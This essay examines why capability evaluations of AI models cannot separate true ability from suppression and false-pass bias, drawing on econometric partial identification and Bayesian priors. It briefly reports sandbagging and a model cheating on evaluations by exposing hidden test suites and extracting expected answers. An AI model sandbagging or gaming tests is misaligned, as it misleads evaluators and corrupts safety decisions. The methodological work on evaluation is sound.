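# Inferring AI capability from biased evaluations when the bias cannot be identified

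## Why more testing cannot separate capability from bias

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators run the model on a set of tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program or answering chemistry questions, then grade the results and usually summarize them as a pass rate. Developers publish pass rates when they release a model, and some also use them to make safety decisions. For instance, evaluation results inform decisions under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules that ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities have become. A flawed evaluation can therefore do more harm than misranking a model. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release.

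A pass rate depends on more than the model's ability. A model may fail because the evaluators set it up badly, or pass because its training data contained the answers. Both are examples of bias, an error that pushes results in one direction instead of scattering them around the right value. Bias is hard to manage because evaluators usually can't tell its size from the results, and running the same test again, even a million times, doesn't change that.

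Suppose a model passes 40% of its runs on a set of hard tasks, and its developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can really pass more than 50%. Whether the safeguards can wait depends on why the other 60% of runs failed and whether the 40% were real successes.

### From a score to a claim about capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that many evaluators share. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a benchmark score as the output of a procedure in which the model is only one input. The others are the choice of tasks, the prompt, the decoding strategy (how the software picks each next word from the model's probabilities), the rule for reading and scoring answers, and residual noise. This noise includes wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and contamination, which is the leak of test material into training data. Changing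 any of these inputs can change the score even when the model stays the same.

Evaluators therefore have to infer a model's capability from its score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this inference always rests on some theory of capability, whether or not the evaluator states one. Nearly all published scores rest on classical test theory, an early twentieth-century theory from educational testing. It treats an observed score as a true score plus a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the test-taker's ability. If those assumptions hold, more testing does solve the problem, because with enough tests the average score gets as close to the true score as the evaluator needs.

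Jo and Wilson find the assumption tolerable for people but think AI systems systematically violate it. A model's results shift with the wording of a question, the software settings and the surrounding context. Benchmarks usually contain only one wording of each question, and the same few people tend to write all the questions, so we have little reason to expect the shifts to cancel out. To recover the true score, Jo and Wilson have to assume that the shifts average to zero across all the natural ways of phrasing a question. Without that assumption, a poor result could reflect a weak model or unlucky wording, and no one could tell which from the results.

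Engineers don't need a theory of capability to check whether this week's version of a model beats last week's. A crude score is good enough, provided the bias stays about the same from one version to the next. Jo and Wilson accept this use as legitimate, though they point out that it still commits the engineers to a view about which variation matters. But the developer in the example promised something about what the model can do, and that can't be verified by ranking versions.

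The *observed pass rate*, q, is the share of evaluation runs scored as passes. The *true success rate*, θ (theta), is the share the model would pass if the evaluators brought out everything it can do, it was trying, it had no leaked answers and didn't cheat, and the grading was correct. Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, extra training or the surrounding software (the *scaffold*). In the example, q is 0.40, and nobody has observed θ.

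### What pushes a score down, and what pushes it up

Two more quantities, both bias parameters, connect q to θ. The *suppression rate*, s, is the share of would-be passes recorded as failures for any reason. The *false-pass rate*, f, is the share of would-be failures recorded as passes for any reason. The scores alone do not determine s or f.

Weak elicitation is probably the most common source of suppression. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and how much computation a model may use while answering, and that test conditions often differ from those in real products. Refusals also raise s, since a model that declines a chemistry question may well know the answer. So does sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. Harsh grading has the same effect when the grader rejects correct work.

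Test answers in the training data, cheating during the test, and lenient grading can all raise f. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of advanced models, defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some of METR's test runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included code in its intermediate submissions that exposed a hidden test suite. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

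Evaluators must then decide how to score runs in which the model cheated, and either choice can bias the result. Counting them as successes raises f. METR's standard practice is to count them as failures, which removes these false passes but may raise s, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR's estimate of the task length at which the model succeeds half the time was about 11 hours with cheating scored as failure, and over 270 hours with cheating scored as success.

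A single benchmark can suffer from both kinds of bias at once. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects, graded by automated tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation detail. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix fails with an import error. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out.

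The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, which could still suppress scores a lot.

The same audit also found leaks when OpenAI had one model probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Sometimes both biases affect the same task. GPT-5.2 solved a problem whose tests required a parameter that the description never explicitly asked for, and its written reasoning showed knowledge of the release notes where the parameter appeared. An equally able model without that knowledge could have written a sensible fix and failed.

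OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the public logs of past changes). So a new benchmark may change s and f without making them small.

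### The measurement equation

The four quantities fit together by counting. Imagine 1,000 runs by a model with a true success rate θ. About 1,000 × θ of them are would-be passes, and a fraction 1 − s of those survive to be recorded as passes. The remaining 1,000 × (1 − θ) are would-be failures, and a fraction f of those slip through as passes too. Adding the two groups and dividing by 1,000 gives

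q = θ(1 − s) + (1 − θ)f.

Results from a finite number of runs scatter randomly around this value, and the scatter disappears over unlimited runs. The equation assumes very little because it follows from the definitions. It holds even if suppression affects some tasks much more than others, because s and f are averages over all runs. Assigning values to s and f requires further assumptions.

Multiplying out gives q = f + θ(1 − s − f), and solving for θ gives

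θ = (q − f)/(1 − s − f).

An evaluator who knew s and f could calculate the true success rate θ from the score q. If q = 0.40, s = 0.20 and f = 0, then θ is 0.40/0.80 = 0.50. Of the 1,000 runs, 500 were would-be passes, and the evaluation recorded 100 of them as failures. If instead s = 0 and f is about 0.14, the same score gives a θ of 0.30. In that case 300 runs were would-be passes, and the evaluation also recorded 100 of the 700 would-be failures as passes.

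Jo and Wilson describe a closely related equation from educational testing. In cognitive diagnostic models, a student who has the skills for a question still gets it wrong with a "slip" probability, and a student who lacks them gets it right with a "guess" probability. The match isn't exact, because slip and guess depend on whether the student has the skills, while s and f depend on whether a particular run would have succeeded under ideal conditions. A correct guess therefore counts towards θ, though it wouldn't count as skill in a cognitive diagnostic model.

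The formula for θ breaks down when s + f = 1. The denominator is then zero and q equals f whatever θ is, so the score contains no information about the model at all. That might look like a mathematical curiosity, but something very like it has happened. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which a model has to download pages of trade records from a deliberately unreliable service, clean them up and submit the result. The grader checked the format of the submission and the accompanying self-report, and never compared the records with the true ones. A fabricated set of records scored 0.987. The correct set also scored 0.987. (These are graded scores and not pass rates, so the correspondence with s and f is loose.)

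The scaffold made things worse because it handled retries, duplicate removal and final submission. Two leading models tied at 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When Zhang and colleagues gave those tasks to the model and graded against the true records, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 to 0.000. Correcting only the grader left every model tied, because the scaffold still handled those tasks. Zhang and colleagues also allow for keeping the scaffold and reporting the score as a measurement of the whole system, since the scaffold's help is a bias only if the claim is about the model.

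### Different models, identical scores

This difficulty is called a failure of identification, and economists have thought about it for a century. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) traces the textbook case to Philip Wright, who in 1915 examined an apparent demand curve for pig iron that sloped upwards, as though buyers wanted more when the price rose. It was really a supply curve, because demand had shifted over the years and the recorded prices and quantities traced out the sellers' behaviour. A longer record of the same sort would have produced the same misleading curve.

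Lewbel defines identification in terms of what would be "knowable from unlimited amounts of whatever type of data we have". A parameter is *identified* if that knowledge, together with the model's assumptions, leaves only one possible value. Two values are *observationally equivalent* if both could give rise to the same unlimited data. Identification comes before estimation because no estimation method will converge on the true value of an unidentified parameter as data accumulate.

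Suppose model A has a true success rate of 0.40 and an unbiased evaluation, while model B has a true success rate of 0.50 and an evaluation that suppresses a fifth of its would-be passes. Each run of either model has a 40% chance of being recorded as a pass. If the runs are independent, any particular sequence of passes and failures is equally likely to come from A or B, so no statistic computed from the sequence can favour one over the other, however many runs there are. The same is true of any other combination of success rate and bias that gives a 40% pass rate.

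| True success rate θ | Suppression rate s | False-pass rate f | Observed pass rate q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0 | about 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | any | 0.40 |

Similar ties occur in AI evaluations with quite different designs. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) considers a set-up in which one model writes a question, another answers it, and the first then looks for mistakes in the answer. If the answer survives, the paper points out, the question may have been easy, or the critic may have missed a real error. An evaluator who believes the question was easy should lower the rating for question-writing and raise the one for answering. An evaluator who believes the critic missed an error should lower the rating for criticism. The record of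 the episode is identical in both cases. The paper proposes estimating one combined ability instead of rating question-writing and criticism separately. In the running example, the equivalent would be to report q as performance under these test conditions and make no claim about θ. That would be honest, but it would not show whether the developer's promise holds, because the promise is about θ.

Adding data helps if the data are of a new kind. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) show this in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* for tests that alter an input and measure how the output changes. In their example, a model has to report the speed of a droplet from a video of it falling past a printed ruler. If the evaluators relabel the ruler so that each mark stands for twice the distance, the reported speed should double. If it doesn't change, the model may be tracking the droplet and ignoring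 the ruler, or it may be giving the same answer to everything. Relabelling the ruler by a factor of ten or a hundred doesn't show which explanation is right. The evaluators can find out by rescaling the whole picture, droplet and ruler together, because a model that tracks the droplet and ignores the ruler will then change its answer.

Khanbayov and colleagues prove that a test of this sort needs at least as many independent alterations as there are inputs, and that a stronger version of an old alteration never replaces a new one. The proof covers only models whose answers change by the same factor whatever the starting point, so it is narrower than the paper's title. One corollary that matters for capability testing is that the record is the same whether a model ignores an input by accident or because somebody trained it to. Similarly, the value of s doesn't show its cause, because a bad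 prompt and deliberate sandbagging can suppress the same number of passes and produce the same pass rate.

### Sampling error shrinks and bias stays

Evaluators have good tools for a different kind of uncertainty, sampling error, which is the scatter that comes from having a limited number of runs. For example, another 400 runs of the same model would probably not produce exactly 160 passes again. Miller (2024) sets out the standard treatment in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For independent results scored pass or fail, the standard error of the pass rate, a measure of its typical scatter, is √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the pass rate and n is the number of results. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate.

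With q = 0.40 and 400 runs, the standard error is about 0.024 and the interval is about 0.35 to 0.45. With 40,000 runs, a hundred times as many, the interval is ten times narrower, from 0.395 to 0.405.

The calculation assumes that each run uses a task drawn independently of the others. Running the same 400 tasks a hundred times each would average out the randomness in the model's answers but not the randomness in the choice of tasks. In an example of Miller's where difficulty is spread evenly, no amount of repetition can cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by more than two thirds. Related questions also violate the independence assumption. On one reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

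If the evaluators do all of this properly, they will have an excellent estimate of q. The interval from 0.395 to 0.405 excludes a long-run *pass rate* of 0.50 beyond reasonable doubt, but it does not exclude a *true success rate* of 0.50. Model B has a true success rate of exactly 0.50 and would produce the same interval after 40,000 runs. A narrow interval may even be more misleading than a wide one, because it looks conclusive and readers can easily confuse the two rates.

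In one version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the scaffold let the model decide only whether to retry or skip a download after a fault. They wanted to know how that decision affected the results, but the models never chose to skip in 120 episodes, so there was nothing to compare retrying with. "No sample size repairs it," they write, because the effect is unidentified and not merely hard to detect.

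Bayesian statistics doesn't solve the problem either, though it makes the problem easier to see. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the unknown quantities before seeing the data. Updating the prior on the data gives a *posterior*, which describes what the evaluator should believe afterwards. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) uses this approach to evaluate models. If the prior treats every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then 160 passes in 400 runs give a posterior centred very close to 0.40, and more runs narrow it around the long-run pass rate.

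That average is again q. Hariri and colleagues want to rank models reliably from few trials, and their method seems sound for that purpose. Their framework can also record refusals as a separate category, which shows how many there were but not how many of the refused tasks the model could have done. To get a posterior for θ, an evaluator also needs a prior for s and f. The scores fit all combinations of θ, s and f with the same q equally well, so the prior's assumptions still affect the posterior however many tests are run.

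### How much a score of 40% leaves open

The *identified set* contains every parameter value that would remain compatible with both the data and the stated assumptions, even if the data were unlimited. Calculating it separates the values that the data rule out from those that the evaluator rules out by assumption.

Suppose first that the evaluators are sure there were no false passes, so f = 0, but know nothing about s. The equation becomes θ = 0.40/(1 − s). With no suppression, θ is 0.40, and it rises with s until it reaches 1 at s = 0.60. A higher s would require the model to succeed on more than 100% of its runs. So θ can lie anywhere from 0.40 to 1. That range is about sixty times as wide as the confidence interval from 40,000 runs, and increasing the number of runs to four million would not narrow it.

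The score does rule out every θ below 0.40, given the assumption about f. With only 400 runs, sampling error makes that bound uncertain, and a cautious evaluator would put it nearer 0.35. Without the assumption, s and f are both free, and θ can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. A model that can do nothing would score 0.40 if the evaluation counted two fifths of its failures as successes, and a perfect model would score 0.40 if the evaluation counted three fifths of its successes as failures. In Lewbel's terms, θ is then not even partially identified, because unlimited data would exclude no value of it.

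Khanbayov and colleagues cite an argument by Barnett and Thiergart that behavioural tests can't put an upper limit on a capability, because failing to find it is not evidence that it is absent. The first claim fits the calculation, since the upper end of the range is 1 when s is unrestricted. The second seems too strong as a general rule. If an evaluator has some reason to think heavy suppression is unlikely, that reason makes a low score evidence against high capability.

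Not all values of s and f are plausible, and the practical question in the running example is only whether θ exceeds 0.50. At θ = 0.50, the measurement equation becomes q = 0.50 − (s − f)/2, so q = 0.40 requires s to exceed f by exactly 0.20. As long as s + f is below 1, so that abler models score higher, the true success rate is above 0.50 when s − f is more than 0.20 and below 0.50 when it is less.

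Ordinary errors can produce a gap that large. Suppose a mediocre prompt loses a tenth of the would-be passes, refusals lose a tenth of what is left, and an over-strict grader loses a tenth of what is left after that. Then s = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.27. With no false passes, θ is about 0.55, so the developer owes the safeguards. If leaked answers also turn a tenth of the would-be failures into passes, the gap falls to about 0.17 and θ to about 0.48, so the developer does not owe them.

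## How the prior decides the answer

Whether the developer in the example must add extra safeguards depends on how far suppression exceeds false passes, which evaluators can't work out from the scores alone. But they usually know something about it. They may know that the grader is overly strict, or that similar models gained a lot from a better prompt. If they express these beliefs as a prior for s and f, a Bayesian analysis gives a probability that θ exceeds 0.50.

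With a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1, the method always gives a number. Suppose the evaluators have unlimited runs, a pass rate of exactly 0.40 and certainty that there were no false passes, so the only remaining uncertainty is the suppression rate. Evaluators who calculate correctly from these same data can still disagree about the probability that θ exceeds 0.50, because they have different priors for the suppression rate. An evaluator who expects suppression of about 5% can get a probability of 2%, and one who expects about 20% can get 50%. One who treats all suppression rates as equally likely gets 76%.

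### The part of the prior that data never revise

*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) discusses a simple case in which rounding hides the exact value. Suppose, for example, that a survey records ages in completed years and the average recorded age is 30. Rounding down removes less than a year from each age, so the true average is between 30 and 31. The survey can't show where in that range it is, because it didn't record birthdays. An analyst who answers 30.5 is relying on a reasonable belief from outside the survey, that birthdays fall evenly through the year.

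The general treatment splits the unknowns into φ (phi), which determines the distribution of the data, and λ (lambda), which has no effect on that distribution once φ is known. In the survey, φ is the average recorded age and λ is the average amount lost to rounding. In the running example, φ is the long-run pass rate q and λ is the suppression rate s, and together they give θ = q/(1 − s).

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data for given values of the unknowns. Here the likelihood depends only on φ. The prior for both unknowns is the prior for φ times the prior for λ given φ, so the posterior is

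p(φ, λ | data) = p(φ | data) × p(λ | φ).

The last factor, p(λ | φ), does not depend on the data. Florens and Simoni (2021) explain in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that once φ is fixed, the posterior for the unidentified part is the same as its prior. More runs concentrate p(φ | data) at the true pass rate but leave p(λ | φ) as the evaluator specified it.

In an ordinary problem, enough data overwhelm any reasonable prior, and the posterior converges to a single value. When the bias cannot be identified, the posterior converges instead to a distribution spread over the identified set. *Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2010) describes this limit. Jiang's theorem covers problems like the survey, where the limit is roughly the prior restricted to the identified set.

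Poirier's *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (1998) concludes that there is "no Bayesian free lunch". A proper prior makes the analysis possible, but the data provide no information about some quantities, whose prior and posterior are identical. In the running example, one such quantity can be the share of a model's shortfall from a perfect score that is due to suppression. A model can fall short because it lacks ability or because the evaluation loses its passes, and q = θ(1 − s) multiplies the two effects. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the total shortfall, −log q, is the sum of −log θ, which is due to inability, and −log(1 − s), which is due to suppression. If the evaluator treats all values of θ and all values of s as equally likely, and θ and s as independent, then the share due to suppression is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 both before and after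 the test, whatever the score.

Poirier also warns about improper priors, whose total probability is infinite. Some analysts use them to avoid favouring any value. One candidate for s is a prior that is flat in the log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)). The data usually make the posterior finite even when the prior is not, but they can't here because the runs never rule out values of s arbitrarily close to zero, where the prior has infinite weight.

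### Three priors for one score

The figures of 2%, 50% and 76% come from a short calculation. The evaluators start by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and they choose a prior density p(s) for suppression that doesn't depend on θ. For a given s, pass rates in a narrow band around 0.40 correspond to success rates in a band that is wider by a factor of 1/(1 − s). A larger s therefore takes in more of the prior for θ. The posterior density of s is then proportional to

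p(s)/(1 − s), for s between 0 and 0.6.

The density stops at s = 0.6 because a higher s would need a θ above 1. Since θ exceeds 0.50 exactly when s exceeds 0.20, the probability that θ exceeds 0.50 is the fraction of the density's area above s = 0.20. For a uniform p(s), the area above 0.20 is ln(0.8/0.4) ≈ 0.693 and the whole area is ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.916, so the probability is about 76%.

The other two priors are beta distributions, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has an average of a/(a + b) and narrows as a + b grows. With Beta(1, 19), the answer is very nearly 0.8^18, or 0.018.

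| Prior on s | Average s under the prior | Probability that s > 0.20, before the test | Probability that θ > 0.50, before the test | Probability that θ > 0.50, after unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 19) | 0.05 | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| Beta(4, 16) | 0.20 | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 80% | 50% | 76% |

All three evaluators began with even odds that the model was above the threshold. Unlimited testing ought to bring them into agreement, but it made them disagree. Every value in the last column is within five percentage points of that evaluator's initial opinion about s.

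If the evaluators had only 400 runs instead of unlimited runs, the figures in the last column would change by about two points at most, whereas the choice between these priors changes them by 74 points.

### Why a flat prior is not neutral

A uniform prior on s is deeply pessimistic about the evaluation. It implies an 80% chance that the evaluation loses more than a fifth of the passes the model should get, and a 50% chance that it loses more than half. Few people who believed that about their own evaluation would publish its results. An evaluator might choose this prior to avoid taking sides, since it favours no value of s over another, and not notice the pessimism that produces the 76%.

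A prior can also be flat in one quantity and uneven in another. Suppose the evaluator learns the pass rate first and then spreads belief evenly over the remaining values of s, from 0 to 0.6. The probability that θ exceeds 0.50 is then 67%. If the evaluator instead spreads belief evenly over the remaining values of θ, from 0.40 to 1, the probability is 83%. Both choices look equally modest, and the runs provide no evidence for choosing between them.

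The problem gets worse if the evaluator tries to be careful by breaking suppression down into a poor prompt, refusals and a harsh grader, and giving each its own uniform prior. The three losses compound, so the average combined suppression under this prior is 87.5%, and the probability that θ exceeds 0.50 rises to 99%. It rises only because she has listed more possible causes of suppression, not because she has learned anything new about the model.

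Liao and Jiang (2010) point out in *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* that a flat prior over several parameters can give individual parameters posteriors that aren't flat, because of the shape of the identified region. In the running example, the pairs of θ and s that fit a pass rate close to 0.40 form a thin curved strip, which is thicker where θ is low. With uniform priors on both, the posterior density of θ is 2.5 times as high at 0.40 as at 1. A reader could mistake that slope for evidence that the model is weak.

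### What a score can rule out

The scores provide some information about suppression. The uniform prior gave a 40% chance to values of s above 0.6, and the posterior gives them none. The average value of s falls from 0.50 to about 0.35. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) calls this indirect learning. The data determine φ, and φ rules out some values of λ.

How much the evaluator learns this way depends on the score. If there are no false passes, a model that passes 90% of its runs can't have a suppression rate above 10%, while a model that passes 5% could have any rate up to 95%. This upper limit is therefore nearly useless when a model has done badly, which is when evaluators mostly worry about suppression.

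An evaluator's beliefs about s can also change because she thinks s is related to something the data measure. Florens and Simoni show that when the prior links an unidentified parameter to an identified one, data about the identified one change the distribution of both. For example, she might believe that refusals are common in more capable models. A change in the score would then change her view of s, but only because of that belief, and someone who didn't share it would have no reason to revise theirs.

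Indirect learning also allows a limited check on the prior. Suppose an evaluator is sure that f = 0 and that the test loses at least 70% of would-be passes. She could not explain a pass rate of 40%, because even a perfect model would pass at most 30%, so one of her assumptions must be wrong. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) turns this into a diagnostic by calculating the posterior probability that no parameter value satisfies all the assumptions. The check detects only priors that conflict with the data, and all three priors in the table pass it.

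### Separate priors in practice: accounting misconduct

Financial regulators have a problem with the same structure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes enforcement notices against companies that misreport their accounts, but nobody knows how many companies misreport without being caught. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct*, tried to estimate the overall rate of misconduct. They define misconduct as anything that would have led to a notice if someone had brought it to the SEC's attention, so the SEC never catches an innocent company. The rate of caught misconduct is then the rate of misconduct multiplied by the chance of discovery. This is the equation q = θ(1 − s), with misconduct in place of ability and discovery in place of accurate recording.

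Hahn and colleagues' data cover 6,641 profitable US companies from 2004 to 2010, or 25,889 company-years, and the SEC caught misconduct in about 0.5% of them. The rate of caught misconduct can be estimated from the data, so they fitted it with a flexible regression that assumes little about how company characteristics matter. The chance that misconduct is discovered can't be, so they wrote an explicit prior for it and gave reasons for each piece. They assumed that misconduct in earlier years was more likely to have been discovered, because the SEC can issue notices long afterwards. They also assumed that discovery was about six times as likely for the company with the most press coverage as for one with none, and about twice as likely in industries where whistleblowers can collect a reward. They set the average chance of discovery at 30%.

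Dividing 0.5% by 30% gives about 1.7%, but the estimate can be much higher because some companies have a far smaller chance of discovery than others, and each of those companies can raise it a lot. Hahn and colleagues tried eight versions of the prior. Two settings controlled how far the chance of discovery could differ from their formula and how likely misconduct could be at any one company. The overall rate did not exceed 15% in any version.

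The eight versions also included two sets of assumptions about what gets companies caught. In one, a company's cash holdings and income didn't affect discovery, and the results suggested that cash-rich companies misbehaved less and high earners more. In the other, cash made misconduct easier to hide and high income attracted the SEC's attention, and the results suggested that cash-rich companies misbehaved more and high earners less. So the data could not settle even the direction of these effects, and reporting only one version would have hidden this.

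The 15% ceiling looks more reliable, particularly because a separate study had put the rate between 4.74% and 15%. That study used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after which new auditors re-examined its clients' books. Hahn and colleagues don't put much weight on the agreement. Their assumptions about the average chance of discovery and the cap on misconduct at any one company largely determined their result, and they didn't vary the 30%. They expect studies with similar assumptions to reach similar conclusions because the data contain limited information.

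Keeping the two priors separate also lets the analyst fit the flexible regression once and then combine its output with as many priors on discovery as anyone proposes. Evaluators could do the same with a pass rate. But a prior written directly for s given q differs from one written for s and θ separately, as the figures of 67% and 76% showed. Hahn and colleagues therefore advise checking what each choice implies about the other quantities.

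Hahn and colleagues also compared their approach, which uses separate priors, with a model that gets a single answer by assuming a particular mathematical form for misconduct and discovery. That model was clearly more accurate on simulated data that matched the assumed form, but badly wrong on simulated data that didn't. Their approach stayed roughly right on the mismatched data, provided the prior on discovery was good.

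### Giving some weight to "no bias"

Many evaluators would say that there may well be no serious bias, but wouldn't want to assume it. Gustafson's 2020 paper studies priors that express this view by putting some probability on an assumption that would identify the answer and the rest on a model without it. His example is an HIV survey of 787 people with 52 positive results, 699 negative ones and 36 missing. The share of the sample that is positive could be anywhere from 6.6%, if all the missing results were negative, to 11.2%, if all were positive. Assuming that the missing people resemble the others gives a single estimate of 6.9%, but that assumption can't be checked from the survey data.

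Gustafson gave a prior probability of one half to the assumption that the people with missing results resembled the others. The data cannot test this assumption, but its probability rose to 79% because of how he wrote the two priors. His prior without the assumption favoured surveys with about half of the results missing, while his prior with it treated every share of missing results as equally likely. Only 4.6% of the results were missing, which fits the second prior better. The increase is therefore not evidence about whether the missing people resembled the others.

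In simulations with unlimited data, this kind of averaging reduced the typical error by 16% when the assumption held in half of the cases, and increased it by 12% when it never held. That trade-off is reasonable for someone with good grounds for the assumption, but the assumption's posterior probability is still a poor guide to whether it is true.

The prior also decides the answer when the evidence is a pass rate. Suppose an evaluator gives even odds to no suppression and to a uniform prior on s. A score of 40% moves the odds only to 52:48 in favor of no suppression, and the probability that θ exceeds 0.50 is 36%. A score of 90% would raise the weight on no suppression to about 90%, even though a success rate of 0.95 with 5% suppression would produce almost the same score.

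### Whether such a posterior is worth reporting

Statisticians disagree about what to do with a posterior that never narrows to a point. According to Florens and Simoni, Dennis Lindley saw no real difficulty, because a proper prior always gives a well-defined posterior. Kline and Tamer (2016) argue that the data can show no more than the identified set, since it "exhausts the information" about the parameter. On that view, a distribution inside the set contains no further information from the data, and presenting it as a result risks passing off an assumption as evidence.

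The most careful defence of using the posterior's shape inside the identified set is in Gustafson's *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2011). He scored each distribution by the probability density it placed at the true value, and compared the Bayesian posterior with simpler choices such as spreading belief evenly over the set. In one test case, a medical trial in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment, the posterior density at the true value was typically 10% to 15% higher than under the simpler choices. He also found that two situations with the same identified set could lead to different posteriors, so the data contained some information beyond the set. That extra information improved the score by about 2.4% in the trial and by almost nothing in a second example, on genes and environment.

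This doesn't really refute Kline and Tamer, because the extra information becomes available only through the prior. The larger gain is also conditional, because Gustafson averaged over situations drawn from the analyst's own prior, which guarantees that the Bayesian does best. When he then drew the situations from a very different distribution, the posterior kept its advantage over the flat one, but he varied only the mix of patient types, and in only one direction.

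A confident prior on s can do much worse than spreading belief evenly over the identified set. Suppose the evaluator uses a Beta(1, 19) prior. If the evaluation loses 40% of the passes, her posterior density at the true θ is about 600 times lower than under the even spread. If it loses none, her density there is 27 times higher.

A reader may not be able to tell that this has happened. With unlimited runs, the evaluator's 95% credible interval, the range that holds 95% of her posterior, would be 0.40 to 0.47. That seems to clear the model, though the identified set extends to 1. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) prove in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that, in large samples, the Bayesian interval typically leaves out part of the estimated identified set, while a conventional confidence interval extends slightly beyond it. With 400 runs, the evaluator's conventional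 interval would be roughly 0.35 to 1.

An analyst who finds the prior on s too hard to defend can do without it. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, put a posterior on the identified set. The edges of the set depend only on φ, so the prior on s doesn't affect them, and with enough data the remaining prior has little influence. Another option is to keep a prior on s but vary it over a set of candidates.

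The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about what to tell the reader. The developer's decision about the safeguards will rest on some view of where θ lies between 0.40 and 1, and it is better to write that view down than to leave it as a hunch. But an outsider who hears only that there is a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold will think the tests showed it. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the identified set and the prior given φ alongside the Bayesian interval, which seems right. The developer would then report that θ is at least 0.40 if there were no false passes and that the 2% depends on assuming suppression of around 5%, and would give reasons to believe the 5%.

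### What could justify a prior on suppression

One way to judge a prior is to work out how much evidence would justify it. If an evaluator began with a uniform prior on s, checked 18 would-be passes and found that the test had recorded them all correctly, her posterior would be Beta(1, 19). If the test had lost three of the 18, it would be Beta(4, 16). The difference between a 2% and a 50% chance of crossing the threshold therefore comes from three lost passes. Anyone who proposes Beta(1, 19) without such a check is claiming the knowledge it would have given them. Jiang notes that the posterior from one study can serve as the prior for another, and this is probably the best source for a prior. However, the checks must involve the same sort of model and task, or they measure a different suppression rate.

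Where no such check exists, evaluators could follow the accounting study and make a separate argument about each cause of suppression. Refusals are the easiest to assess because evaluators can count them. If 6% of all runs ended in a refusal and the model passed 40%, refusals prevented at most 6 of every 46 would-be passes, or 13%. Audits such as OpenAI's of SWE-bench Verified can find grading errors, but the share of flawed tasks is only a rough guide to suppression, because a flawed task doesn't reject every correct solution.

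A prior for weak elicitation is harder to set. Evaluators could look at how much earlier models improved once somebody found a better prompt or scaffold, and assume that the new model has similar room to improve. But the record includes only the improvements that somebody found, just as the SEC's notices include only the misconduct that somebody discovered. The new model may also have more or less room to improve than its predecessors did. A prior for sandbagging is harder still to set, because successful sandbagging leaves no case on record. A low count of known cases could mean either that sandbagging is rare or that it succeeds.

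Whoever chooses the prior has considerable control over the result. A developer who wants to avoid paying for safeguards has a reason to prefer Beta(1, 19), and once the score is known, anyone can pick a prior that gives the conclusion they want. Evaluators can make this harder by publishing the prior and their reasons for it before the first run.

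## Bounds that hold whatever the prior on the bias

Publishing a prior in advance makes it harder to manipulate but no easier to justify. An evaluator who can't defend any prior on s and f can instead report the identified set, using only assumptions she can defend. Economists call this approach partial identification. Charles Manski developed it into a research programme from 1989 onwards, though Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces such bounds back to the 1920s.

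In Molinari's account, the analyst starts with what can be learned from the data alone, assuming little more than that a larger sample would reveal how the recorded outcomes are distributed. The analyst then adds assumptions and reports how each one changes the range of possible values. The goal is to show readers how much of the conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions, whether or not the range eventually shrinks to a single value.

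### Runs with missing or untrustworthy outcomes

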